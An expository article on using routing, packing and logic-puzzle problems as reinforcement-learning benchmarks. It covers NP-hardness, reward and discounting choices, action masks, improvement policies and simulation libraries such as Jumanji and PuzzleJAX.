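# Combinatorial optimisation problems as tests for reinforcement learning: routing, packing and logic puzzles

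## The problems and why they are used to test reinforcement learning

Combinatorial optimisation is the part of mathematics and computer science concerned with finding the best arrangement among a finite but usually enormous number of possibilities. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Operations researchers have studied such problems since the middle of the twentieth century and have written specialised programs that solve many of them well. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in this field have used the same problems, along with logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Sokoban, to train and test their systems.

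These problems are attractive as tests because a short program can generate new instances on demand, where an instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as 50 particular cities to visit. Changing a single number makes the next instance bigger, and another short program scores the answer. Some researchers also hope that success on ever larger instances measures how well a system plans over many steps. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on the problem, and the six below differ more than their usual grouping suggests.

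### Six problems in miniature

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), a salesman has to visit n cities, each exactly once, and return to the start. The task is to find the shortest such round trip, or tour. For example, four cities at the corners of a rectangle 3 km wide and 4 km high, with diagonals of 5 km, have three different tours. The one round the edge is 14 km long, and the two that cross the middle are 16 km and 18 km.

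Capacitated vehicle routing (CVRP) adds a depot and a load limit for each vehicle. Each customer has a demand, every route starts and ends at the depot, and the aim is to minimise total distance. Suppose the depot is at A, each vehicle can carry 10 crates, and customers B, C and D need 6, 5 and 4. B and C together need 11, so they cannot share a route. The best plan serves C and D on one route (5 + 3 + 4 = 12 km) and B on another (6 km), for a total of 18 km, which is 4 km longer than the edge tour. Because of the load limit, the solver must decide which customers share a route as well as the order in which to visit them.

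Bin packing is the task of fitting a set of items into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. With bins of size 10 and items of size 4, 5, 5 and 6, two bins are enough, one for the 4 and the 6 and one for the two 5s. Placing each item, in the order listed, into the first bin with room takes three bins, because the 4 and a 5 go into the first, the other 5 goes into the second, and the 6 fits in neither.

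In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. If the limit is 10, there might be one item of weight 6 and value 30, and two items of weight 5 and value 20 each. The heaviest item has the best value per unit of weight, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others and gives a total value of 30, while packing the two lighter items gives 40.

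Sudoku is a puzzle on a 9×9 grid. The solver fills the empty cells with the digits 1 to 9 so that no row, column or 3×3 box contains a digit twice. A 4×4 version with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes works in the same way:

```
1 . | . 4
. 4 | 1 .
----+----
2 . | . 3
. 3 | 2 .
```

The top row lacks 2 and 3. The second column already has a 3, so the second cell must be 2 and the third cell 3. The same kind of step fills every other blank.

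Sokoban, a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s, puts a warehouse keeper in a walled maze with some boxes and equally many target squares. The keeper can push one box at a time and can never pull. In a simple example, a walled room of 3×3 squares has a box in the centre, a target in the middle of the top row and the keeper in the bottom left corner. The keeper can solve the level by stepping right and then pushing up. Stepping up and then pushing right instead moves the box against the right-hand wall, where the keeper can only slide it up and down. The target is in another column, so the level is lost after two moves. A state from which no sequence of actions reaches a solution is called a dead end. The plain TSP has no dead ends, because the salesman can complete a tour from any partial route, though it may be a long one.

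### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, a learner, called an agent, interacts with an environment, a program that presents a state, accepts an action, and returns the next state and a reward. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a library of 22 such environments, uses the standard formal description, the Markov decision process. This process has six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution μ of starting states, a rule P for how actions change the state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state.

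The agent acts through a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability in each state. If the rewards along the way are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and training aims at a policy whose average return is as high as possible. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally. With γ = 0.9 a reward 20 steps away counts for only about 12% of its face value, so the choice of γ already decides how much the distant future matters to the learner.

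In the rectangle, the state is the current city together with the cities already visited, an action is the choice of the next city, and the reward is minus the distance travelled. An agent that starts at A and goes round the edge collects −3, −4, −3 and −4, a return of −14. Before training, the policy might choose each next city uniformly at random. Tours that go to B first then have an average return of −15, those that go to D first −16, and those that go to C first −17, so the overall average is −16. A typical training method adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more probable and the rest less so. Here it raises the probability of B and lowers that of C. After millions of tours on freshly generated cities, the policy tends to choose sensible moves on sets of cities it was not trained on.

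Reinforcement learning suits problems whose best solutions take a lot of computation to find, because the agent can learn without being shown those solutions. In a routing problem, for example, the environment only has to add up the distances in the agent's tour. Supervised learning, in which a network imitates worked examples, would require solving many instances first.

The difficult part is assigning credit. In the TSP the agent receives some reward at every step, but in Sokoban the natural reward comes only when the last box reaches its target. Success can depend on a push made perhaps a hundred moves earlier, and an agent that moves at random may never receive the reward at all. The horizon is the number of steps over which an early action can affect the result, and researchers interested in planning want agents that can handle longer horizons.

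### What NP-hard means

Papers that use these problems nearly always describe them as NP-hard, a term based on the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of at most 500 km through these cities?" is in NP because a proposed tour can be checked by adding up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so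 a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for them all. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

A program can quickly check that a solution to an optimisation problem is allowed, but in general it can't quickly check that the solution is the best. For a 50-city tour, it looks for repeated or missing cities and adds up 50 distances to get the length. To check that the tour is the shortest, it has to rule out every other tour, and deciding whether a shorter one exists is NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP), even when a good tour is already known. Sudoku doesn't have this problem, because any valid grid that agrees with the clues is the answer. Some optimisation instances also have a short proof that a solution is the best. The four items in the bin-packing example add up to 20, so they can't fit into fewer than two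 bins of size 10. Such proofs are not available in general. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives quick verification as a reason for training language models on NP-hard problems, but this covers only whether a solution obeys the rules and how good it is compared with some other solution.

With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours to check, because the starting city can be fixed, the other n − 1 can be visited in any order, and a tour and its reverse have the same length. That is 3 tours for four cities, 181,440 for ten, and about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. A computer that examined a billion tours a second would need about two years to check every tour of twenty cities. Li and colleagues put the number for 20 cities at 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is 20! and counts every tour 40 times, once for each starting city and direction.

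A large number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. There are 20¹⁸, or about 2.6 × 10²³, ways to join 20 cities into a connected network without loops, far more than there are tours, but finding the cheapest such network (the minimum spanning tree) is easy. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have found a deterministic algorithm for it whose running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. The TSP can also be solved without listing every tour. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 records, for each subset of cities and each possible last city, the shortest path through that subset. It takes roughly n²2ⁿ steps, which is about 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities and can be done in seconds. For 50 cities it is nearly 3 × 10¹⁸, so the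 method eventually becomes impractical as cities are added.

Whether a fundamentally better method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and listed the TSP among tens of thousands of problems that either all have efficient algorithms or all lack them. Basu and Sabin note that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and Aaronson puts his own confidence at 96%. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of an algebraic analogue, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, but these do not settle P versus NP.

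Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems need exponential time, and a well-known conjecture in that direction, the exponential time hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm whose main running-time factor is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which grows more slowly than any such exponential but still far faster than any polynomial. The result will not make any solver faster. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the version of the algorithm that attains this bound is plain exhaustive search on every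 input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### One label, several kinds of difficulty

Knapsack is NP-hard and, in the sizes that most people meet, easy. The reason is a dynamic programme, a method that builds the answer from a table of smaller answers. Take the items one at a time and record, for every weight limit w from 0 up to the real one, the best value so far. When item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, the new entry is

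best(i, w) = max( best(i − 1, w), vᵢ + best(i − 1, w − wᵢ) ),

where the second option applies only if the item fits. In the miniature above, the table holds 30 at limit 10 after the first item. After the second it still holds 30 there and has gained a 20 at limit 5. The third item then combines its own 20 with that earlier 20, and the entry at limit 10 becomes 40. A hundred items and a limit of 1,000 need about 100,000 entries, which is nothing. The trouble starts only when the numbers themselves are huge, because a limit that takes 60 binary digits to write down calls for a table about 10¹⁸ columns wide.

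How well a routing problem can be approximated depends mainly on where the distances come from. If the cities are points in a plane and distances are straight lines (the Euclidean TSP), Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed independently in the late 1990s that for any fixed margin, say 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a tour within that margin of the shortest. For arbitrary tables of distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this at any fixed margin unless P = NP.

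Suppose an algorithm always returned a tour at most c times as long as the shortest. It could then decide whether a round trip through n towns, only some pairs of which are joined by roads, can keep to the roads, which is an NP-complete problem. Set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to cn + 1 if not. If a round trip by road exists, its length is n, so the algorithm must return a tour of length at most cn, which cannot include a hop without a road. If none exists, every tour is longer than cn. The length of the returned tour therefore shows whether a round trip by road exists. The construction depends on unrealistic distances, where a detour through a third town can be far shorter than the direct way. Nearly all the learning research on routing samples points in a square, where tours within a constant factor of the shortest can be found efficiently.

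Bin packing is an intermediate case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee using fewer than 1.5 times the optimal number of bins, because deciding whether items fit in two bins or need three is NP-hard. This limit comes from instances that need few bins. Sorting the items from largest to smallest and putting each into the first bin with room never uses more than 11/9 of the optimum plus one bin, so on large instances this simple rule is within about 22% of the optimum. Other NP-hard problems have limits that remain on large instances. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof of such a limit for vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. A very simple method never chooses more than twice the minimum, and the proof establishes that guaranteeing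 any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

Sudoku is NP-hard only in its generalised form, with grids of n² × n² cells. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, and an ordinary 9×9 puzzle has a fixed size. Strictly, the 50-city TSP is not NP-hard either, for the same reason.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes every problem in NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but in some Sokoban levels the shortest solution grows exponentially with the size of the maze, so it may be too long even to read. The small levels that researchers generate for agents have far shorter solutions, but early pushes still have consequences much later, even in the 3×3 room, and this is what makes Sokoban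 difficult.

### The case for testing with them

Much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning used Atari video games, or board games such as chess and Go. An Atari game has a fixed set of levels, and an agent can score well by learning just those levels. Combinatorial problems avoid this because a program can generate an endless supply of new instances, as Procgen, a 2019 suite of arcade-style games, does with its levels. Li and colleagues call their test "contamination-free" because a program generates its instances, so they cannot have appeared in any training text. However, a language model has probably read the methods for solving them in algorithms textbooks, and a learner can pick up patterns in any generator's output. Bonnet and colleagues point out that combinatorial problems have no canonical distribution of instances, and present this as a reason to let users plug in their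 own generators. This also means that a score depends on both the policy and the generator.

Being able to change a problem's size is a more important reason for using it as a test. Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) built *PUZZLES*, an environment of 40 logic puzzles from Simon Tatham's well-known collection, including Sudoku. They reason that a correct procedure for a puzzle works at any size, so training an agent on small grids and testing it on larger ones shows whether it learned the procedure or only the grids. In most of the puzzles, the number of available actions does not change with the size of the grid, which makes it technically simple to move an agent to a larger one. The test can also be made harder with larger puzzles as learning methods improve.

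Go boards also come in different sizes, and players commonly use 9×9 and 13×13 besides the full 19×19. Generalised Go and chess are also at least as hard, in the worst case, as anything in this section. But Go lacks an independent measure of how good a move was, since researchers have solved it exactly only on very small boards and otherwise measure a program's strength relative to its opponents. Estermann and colleagues contrast logic puzzles with chess and Go because a logic puzzle has a known solution, which makes it easier to design rewards and to give credit for partial progress. In their own baseline experiments, though, they gave a reward only at the end of each attempt. Knowing the final grid also doesn't reveal the shortest sequence of moves, for which they could supply only an upper estimate.

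Li and colleagues give a different first reason, which is that NP-hard problems are intractable, so a language model cannot rely on memory or brute force and has to develop heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give good answers. This confuses the worst case with the particular instance being solved. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but a given generator may never produce one. For example, a thousand cities spaced round a circle form a TSP instance with an astronomical number of tours and an obvious best one. Fortnow likewise writes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Li and colleagues illustrate intractability with a logistics agent routing 20 cities, which the Held–Karp algorithm solves exactly in seconds. Their argument still holds for a model that has to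 reason in written text, which cannot carry out the 4 × 10⁸ steps this takes and so needs a shortcut. A model that may run code needs only to remember the algorithm, so what the test measures depends on the tools the tester permits.

Fast simulation is an advantage of these problems, but it distinguishes them less than its advocates suggest. Bonnet and colleagues wrote environments that run on the same graphics or tensor processors as the neural network. On Connector, a task of wiring up pairs of points on a grid, their agent reached 92% of the best possible performance in about 1.5 hours with 128 processor cores and in 11.5 hours with 8. The full training run of 255 million steps would have taken weeks on an ordinary processor. But programmers have done the same for board games and, in part, for Atari, as the paper's survey of related work notes. These problems can also be simulated exactly,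 which is an advantage over robotics, where simulations only approximate the real world, but not over Atari, whose emulators are also exact.

Bonnet and colleagues want benchmarks closer to industry. Vehicle routing, packing and job scheduling are closer than Atari, although their suite also includes Snake, Tetris and Rubik's Cube. But conventional solvers already do very well on many routing and packing instances. The gap that Bonnet and colleagues identify alongside Google's OR-Tools, a free package of such solvers, is a shortage of software for reinforcement learning, not of solutions. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), Fortnow wrote that he was running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. Learned policies might still be useful where somebody must solve thousands of similar instances very fast, or where the constraints are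 too awkward for standard packages, but researchers would have to show this case by case. The problems are still just as suitable as tests, because strong conventional solvers provide a standard of comparison from outside the field, which a benchmark that no other method could solve would lack.

Having a conventional heuristic's solution to compare against makes graded scores possible, which is the reason Li and colleagues emphasise most. An answer to a logic task usually scores 1 or 0. For a tour, they divide the length found by the heuristic by the length of the model's tour. If the heuristic finds the 14 km route round the rectangle, a model that proposes 16 km scores 0.875 and one that proposes 18 km scores 0.78. The model is therefore rewarded for finding shorter tours well before it finds the best one. Sudoku and Sokoban are hard to grade this way, because a grid with one wrong digit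 is wrong and a Sokoban level with three of four boxes in place may be impossible to finish.

Partial credit makes a problem a weaker test of planning. When cities are scattered at random over a square, a travelling salesman who always goes to the nearest unvisited city ends up with a tour about 25% longer than the shortest, and that figure stays roughly the same from a thousand cities to a million. If the score is the shortest tour's length divided by the salesman's, this rule would earn about 0.8 while looking only one step ahead. Adding cities gives it more decisions to make but does not, on average, lower its score. In the Sokoban room, by contrast, a player who pushes boxes without planning ahead scores nothing.

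## Turning a problem into an environment

A Sokoban level comes with its moves and winning condition, but a list of cities doesn't. To turn the travelling salesman problem into an environment, a designer has to decide what counts as a move, what the agent observes before each move, and when it receives a reward. These choices affect how easily an agent learns, and a careless one can give the highest return to a tour that isn't the shortest.

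### Building a solution one step at a time

Most environments for these problems call for a constructive policy, which builds a solution from nothing, one element at a time. The table gives the usual formulation of five problems, largely as Bonnet and colleagues implement them in Jumanji. In the last, job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

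| Problem | State | Action | Allowed actions | Reward | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | City coordinates, current city, cities visited | Next city | Unvisited cities | Minus the distance | Back at the start after every city |
| CVRP | As TSP, plus demands and remaining load | Next customer, or the depot | Unvisited customers whose demand fits; the depot, unless already there | Minus the distance | Back at the depot after every customer |
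| Knapsack | Weights, values, items packed | Next item | Unpacked items that fit | Value of the item | Nothing more fits |
| Bin packing (one container) | Unpacked items, empty spaces | An item and a space | Pairs that fit | Share of the container that the item fills | Nothing more fits |
| Job shop | Remaining operations, what each machine is doing | A job, or none, for each machine | Jobs whose next operation needs that machine, if it is free | −1 per time step | All jobs finished |

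The state has to include everything the rest of the solution depends on. A salesman in his eleventh city faces the same choices whatever order he visited the first ten in, so the state can omit that order. In vehicle routing, the state also needs the remaining load. In the earlier example, the depot is at A, the vehicle holds 10 crates, and B, C and D demand 6, 5 and 4. A vehicle that drives to B first has 4 crates left, enough for D but not C. If it goes on to D, returns to the depot, and then makes a separate trip to C, it travels 3 + 5 + 4 + 10 = 22 km. The best plan returns to the depot straight from B, then serves C and D in one trip, for a total of 18 km. So the policy has to learn to return to the depot in some cases where the vehicle could still serve another customer.

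*Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Delarue, Anderson and Tjandraatmadja, 2020) treats a whole route as a single action. The best plan in the example then takes two actions instead of five, and the state is just the set of unserved customers, because every route starts at the depot. But the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of customers, so choosing an action becomes an optimisation problem of its own. The paper uses a conventional integer-programming solver to minimise the length of the next route plus a neural network's estimate of the distance needed to serve the remaining customers. Most later work still treats each stop as a separate action.

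In the knapsack problem, the first action can end the episode. With the three items from before, this happens if the agent packs the heaviest one first. According to the knapsack page from InstaDeep, the company where Jumanji originated, Jumanji's default version has 50 items with weights and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight limit is 12.5, about half the items' expected total weight.

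An item could go in far too many positions in a container to list them all, so Jumanji offers only "empty maximal spaces", according to InstaDeep's *BinPack*. These are box-shaped regions that overlap no item and lie inside no larger such region. In two dimensions, a 6×4 item in the corner of a 10×10 floor leaves two overlapping spaces, a strip 4 wide and 10 deep beside the item and a strip 10 wide and 6 deep behind it. The agent chooses an item and a space, and the environment places the item and works out the new spaces. With up to 20 items and the 40 largest spaces, there are at most 800 actions. There is only one container, so the agent's objective is to fill it as full as possible rather than to use the fewest bins. InstaDeep describes the task as equivalent to a three-dimensional knapsack problem.

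Job-shop scheduling is the only problem in the table whose episodes advance with the clock. Suppose job 1 needs machine X for 3 hours and then machine Y for 2, and job 2 needs X for 1 hour and then Y for 4. If X takes job 1 first, Y starts job 1 at hour 3 and job 2 at hour 5, and all the work finishes at hour 9. If X takes job 2 first, Y starts job 2 at hour 1 and job 1 at hour 5, and all the work finishes at hour 7. A reward of −1 per time step gives the second schedule a higher total, but the rewards under the two schedules are the same until hour 7.

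### Rewards and discounting

The rectangle from the first section has cities at A (0,0), B (3,0), C (3,4) and D (0,4), and its three possible tours are 14, 16 and 18 km long. One environment might penalise the agent for the length of each hop, and another might penalise it for the length of the whole tour at the end. Without discounting, both give returns of −14, −16 and −18 for the three tours, so they rank all solutions identically, but the first gives the agent feedback on each hop sooner. With only a final reward, a simple learning method credits or blames all four moves equally.

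With a discount factor of 0.9, the step rewards for the same tour give

- A, B, C, D, A: −(3 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4) = −11.95
- A, D, C, B, A: −(4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 3) = −12.13

The tour is the same length in either direction, but discounting makes later kilometres count for less, so starting with the short side scores better. This doesn't change which tour is best here, because neither of the longer tours scores better than −13.58. If D moves to (6,8), however, the shortest tour is A, B, D, C, A, which is 21.54 km long and has a discounted return of −18.38. The tour A, B, C, D, A is longer, at 22 km, but has a better discounted return of −17.94 because its 10 km leg comes last. An agent that maximised the discounted return perfectly would therefore choose the longer tour.

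With a single final reward, discounting doesn't change which tour scores best in the TSP, because every tour takes the same number of moves and all the returns shrink by the same factor. In vehicle routing it can, because each extra return to the depot adds a move, which delays the final penalty and multiplies it by another 0.9. A plan with one more return to the depot could therefore be up to 11% longer and still score better. Researchers on routing mostly don't discount at all. For example, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) train on minus the undiscounted tour length in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*.

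Puzzles are more awkward because they have no natural step rewards that add up to the real objective, solving the puzzle. Jumanji's Sudoku gives 1 for a correct board and 0 otherwise. Its Sokoban subtracts 0.1 per move, gives 1 for pushing a box onto a target, takes 1 away for pushing it off again, and adds 10 for solving the level. Solving the 3×3 room in two moves therefore gives a total reward of 10.8. If Sokoban didn't take the point back, an agent could push one box on and off a target forever and collect a point each time. An agent can still take an easy point by parking a box on a target where it blocks the way to the others.

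### Action masks

An untrained network gives some probability to every city, including those the salesman has already visited. The usual remedy is an action mask, a list, computed at each step, of the actions that the rules allow. If z(a) is the network's score for action a, and m(a) is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest, the policy is

p(a) = m(a) e^z(a) / Σₖ m(k) e^z(k).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three cities give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the mask removes the first city, the other two get 73% and 27%. *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* (2026) describes how programmers do this in practice, by adding −∞ to the scores of forbidden actions.

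With a mask, the agent doesn't have to learn the rules by breaking them. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as allowed if at least one way of continuing after it leads to a complete solution that satisfies every constraint. An agent with such a mask can never enter a dead end. In the TSP, the allowed actions are the unvisited cities, and in vehicle routing they are the customers whose demand fits.

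This doesn't hold with time windows. Suppose that each kilometre in the original rectangle takes a minute, that C closes at minute 7 and D at minute 12, and that the salesman has reached B at minute 3. He could be at C by minute 7 or at D by minute 8, so a mask that checks only the next stop allows both. If he chooses D, he can't reach C before minute 11, and the tour fails. Bi, Ma and colleagues give a four-stop example of the same kind. Their mask checks one step further and forbids a stop if he couldn't then reach every remaining customer in time when each is considered separately. This rules out going from B to D, but it misses cases where the salesman could still reach either of two customers in time but not both.

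Computing an exact mask at every step, one that rules out each move after which some customer can't be served in time, is NP-hard. If all the windows close at the same moment, checking whether the salesman can still serve everyone means deciding whether a short enough route through the remaining customers exists, which is the yes-or-no version of the TSP. With several vehicles the difficulty mostly goes away, because another vehicle can leave the depot at time 0 and serve any customers the first one missed.

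Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, using 10,000 instances with one salesman, 50 stops and tight time windows. A constructive policy called POMO, trained in the usual way, found no valid tour for any instance. Training it with penalties for lateness reduced the failure rate to 37%, and adding the one-step look-ahead reduced it to 2.7%.

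They also found that an exact mask can make plans worse. Their second test problem combines load limits, time windows, a maximum route length, and customers who both receive and return goods. The exact mask takes little compute here, but it removes more than 60% of the customers from consideration. With 100 customers, a policy trained with the mask produced plans 7.0% longer than those of the conventional package OR-Tools. When they dropped the mask, penalised violations in the reward instead, and rebuilt the few invalid plans afterwards with the mask on, the plans were 1.6% shorter than OR-Tools'. They suggest that strict masks leave too little room to explore. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the mask and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. On ordinary vehicle routing the mask helped slightly, and removing it raised the excess over the best known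 plans from 0.86% to 0.92%.

Li, Zou and colleagues instead let the agent backtrack. Their procedure starts with a mask that may allow stops it should rule out. If the agent runs out of allowed stops, it undoes its last choice, rules that choice out and tries another, up to a fixed number of times. The same partial route can now occur on a first attempt or after several backtracks, so they add the number of backtracks to the state given to the network.

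Masking has the same limit in Sudoku as it does with time windows. A mask can rule out digits that already appear in the row, column or box, but a digit that passes this check may still be wrong. The section on puzzle agents covers how much such masks help on puzzles.

### Changing a complete solution

The other common formulation starts from a complete solution, which can be random, and has an improvement policy change it repeatedly. The state contains the instance, the current solution and the best solution so far. An action is a small change to the current solution. The simplest one for tours is the 2-opt move, which removes two links and reconnects the two pieces with one of them reversed.

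Starting from the worst tour of the rectangle, A, C, B, D, A, one such move removes the diagonals A–C and B–D (10 km) and adds the sides A–B and C–D (6 km). The result is the best tour, and the length falls from 18 km to 14. The usual reward is the improvement on the best solution so far:

reward = max(best length so far − new length, 0),

which is 4 here. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting length minus the best length found. A move that makes the tour longer earns nothing and costs nothing, so the policy can pass through worse tours on the way to better ones.

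A tour of n cities has n(n − 3)/2 possible 2-opt moves, or 4,850 for 100 cities. The episode also has no natural end, so the programmer has to choose when to stop. NeuOpt, a well-known improvement policy, makes up to 5,000 changes per instance. Bi, Cao and colleagues allow at most 20. They train a constructive policy and an improvement policy together, so that the first learns to produce tours that the second can repair quickly. On 10,000 instances with 50 stops and tight time windows, their method took 52 seconds and left 0.00% without a valid tour, to two decimal places. LKH-3, a strong conventional solver, left 0.12% after seven hours, although the learned policies had the advantage of running on a graphics processor.

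This formulation is a less demanding test of planning. A constructive agent cannot undo a bad first hop, but an improvement agent can change it later, so an early mistake need not affect the result.

### Renumbering the cities

Shuffling the list of cities does not change the best tour. With 50 cities there are 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, ways to number the same instance, and a network that treated the numbers as meaningful would have to learn that all these numberings are equivalent. Bonnet and colleagues consider this hopeless to learn from data, so they build the equivalence into the network.

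They use a transformer, which computes a vector of numbers for each city and updates it by taking a weighted average over all the cities:

new hᵢ = Σⱼ w(hᵢ, hⱼ) v(hⱼ).

The weights w depend on the contents of the vectors, such as coordinates, and not on the indices i and j. Shuffling the cities therefore only changes the order in which the computer adds the terms, so each city keeps the same result and the same probability of being next. This property is called equivariance. The network that estimates the value of the whole state must output one number that does not depend on the order of the cities, which it can do by averaging over them.

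The symmetries differ from problem to problem. In packing, the items and the spaces can each be listed in any order, and the network relates each item to the spaces it fits. In Sudoku, swapping all the 3s with all the 6s gives an equivalent puzzle, and so does swapping two columns within the same block of three, but Jumanji's network builds in only the first of these symmetries. Bonnet and colleagues found no obvious way to build in the symmetries of Rubik's Cube, and used a plain network that they expect a better design to beat.

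Routing policies can also exploit geometry. A square map has eight equivalent orientations, counting rotations and reflections, and Bi, Cao and colleagues have their policy solve all eight and keep the best answer. A tour has no fixed beginning, so POMO trains with a different starting city for each attempt. Time windows break that symmetry, because starting in the wrong city makes later visits late. In 2024 Bi, Ma and colleagues found that even on fairly easy instances, POMO failed about 51% of the time with varied starts and under 2% without them. The 2026 work also drops varied starts for such problems.

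### Jumanji and the speed of simulation

Jumanji groups its 22 environments into routing (eleven), packing (five) and logic (six). It uses "routing" loosely, to include Pac-Man and Snake as well as the TSP and CVRP. Later versions of the library add others, such as a foraging task. Every environment has the same three parts. The generator samples a starting state from a random key, the reset function calls the generator and returns that state with the first observation, and the step function carries out one action and marks the end of the episode. Because the generator is separate from the rules, a user can replace uniformly scattered cities with clustered ones without changing anything else.

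The state is separate from the observation because it can contain information that the agent must not see, such as where the mines are in Minesweeper. The environment keeps nothing in memory between calls. Everything it needs, including the random key, is in the state that the caller passes in, so the step function always gives the same output for the same input. This lets JAX, the Python library in which Bonnet and colleagues wrote Jumanji, compile the function and apply it to thousands of instances at once.

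Running the environment on the same graphics or tensor processor as the network speeds up training. Reinforcement learning alternates between choosing actions, simulating their effects and updating the network. Traditionally, the network runs on one of these accelerators and the environment on an ordinary processor, so the accelerator sits idle while data moves between them at every step. Bonnet and colleagues moved the parts to a graphics processor one at a time, using 2,048 parallel copies of Connector, the wiring task. Moving the learning and the choice of actions helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from moving the environment too, which eliminated the data transfers.

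Adding hardware also helps. In their detailed timings, which differ slightly from the figures in the first section, reaching the same 92% target on Connector took 12.8 hours on 8 tensor-processor cores, 4.2 on 16, 3.2 on 32, 2.0 on 64 and 1.4 on 128. They call this almost linear, which seems generous. Sixteen times as many cores cut the time about ninefold, but the first doubling alone cut it threefold, and the remaining eightfold increase in cores cut it only threefold again.

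Accelerators also waste some work because they run the same instruction on every copy. When copies take different actions, the processor computes every possible action for every copy and keeps only the ones it needs. For Rubik's Cube, that means computing 18 turns to make one. Similarly, it computes a reset for every copy even when only some have finished, and a Rubik's Cube reset takes about 100 times as much computation as a step. Jumanji also offers a method that loops over only the finished copies, which can be faster even though it looks slower. The published step speeds leave out resets, so they overstate the overall speed of environments whose instances take a lot of computation to generate.

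### PuzzleJAX

Jumanji's developers wrote the rules of each environment, and usually a network to go with it, by hand. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, start from PuzzleScript, a small language for grid puzzles that the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013. A PuzzleScript game is a list of rules for rewriting neighbouring cells, and Sokoban needs only one:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
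```

If the player moves towards a crate in the next cell, the crate moves the same way. Earle and colleagues translated the engine into JAX and C++, and checked both versions by replaying solutions from the original. More than 2,500 existing games now run as environments with a single format for states and actions, at 2 to 16 times the original speed. The JAX version is faster for games with few rules. The C++ version is about as fast for games with many rules, because the rules have to run one after another and graphics processors do this poorly.

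Writing a reward by hand for thousands of games is impractical, so Earle and colleagues derive one from each game's winning condition. In Sokoban they add up the distances from each target to its nearest crate and reward the agent for reducing the total. Without discounting, these rewards sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, so solving the level still gives the highest return. But good solutions often begin by moving away from the goal, which immediately lowers the agent's reward. In *Atlas Shrank*, a game about stacking boulders into stairs, agents walked along a corridor to stand directly below the exit, several floors down, and almost never escaped that position by chance.

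Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of moves in order of length, completely solved half of about a dozen selected games and did better overall than the trained agents. Earle and colleagues note that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because the two methods explored different numbers of positions. The step limit may also have hurt the agents. They had 100 or 200 moves per attempt, and human players who solved levels of *Atlas Shrank* needed 99 on average, so the lower limit would rule out many solutions as long as the human ones. Language models also did badly, but they had no record of their earlier moves, and Earle and colleagues say the test needs repeating with newer models.

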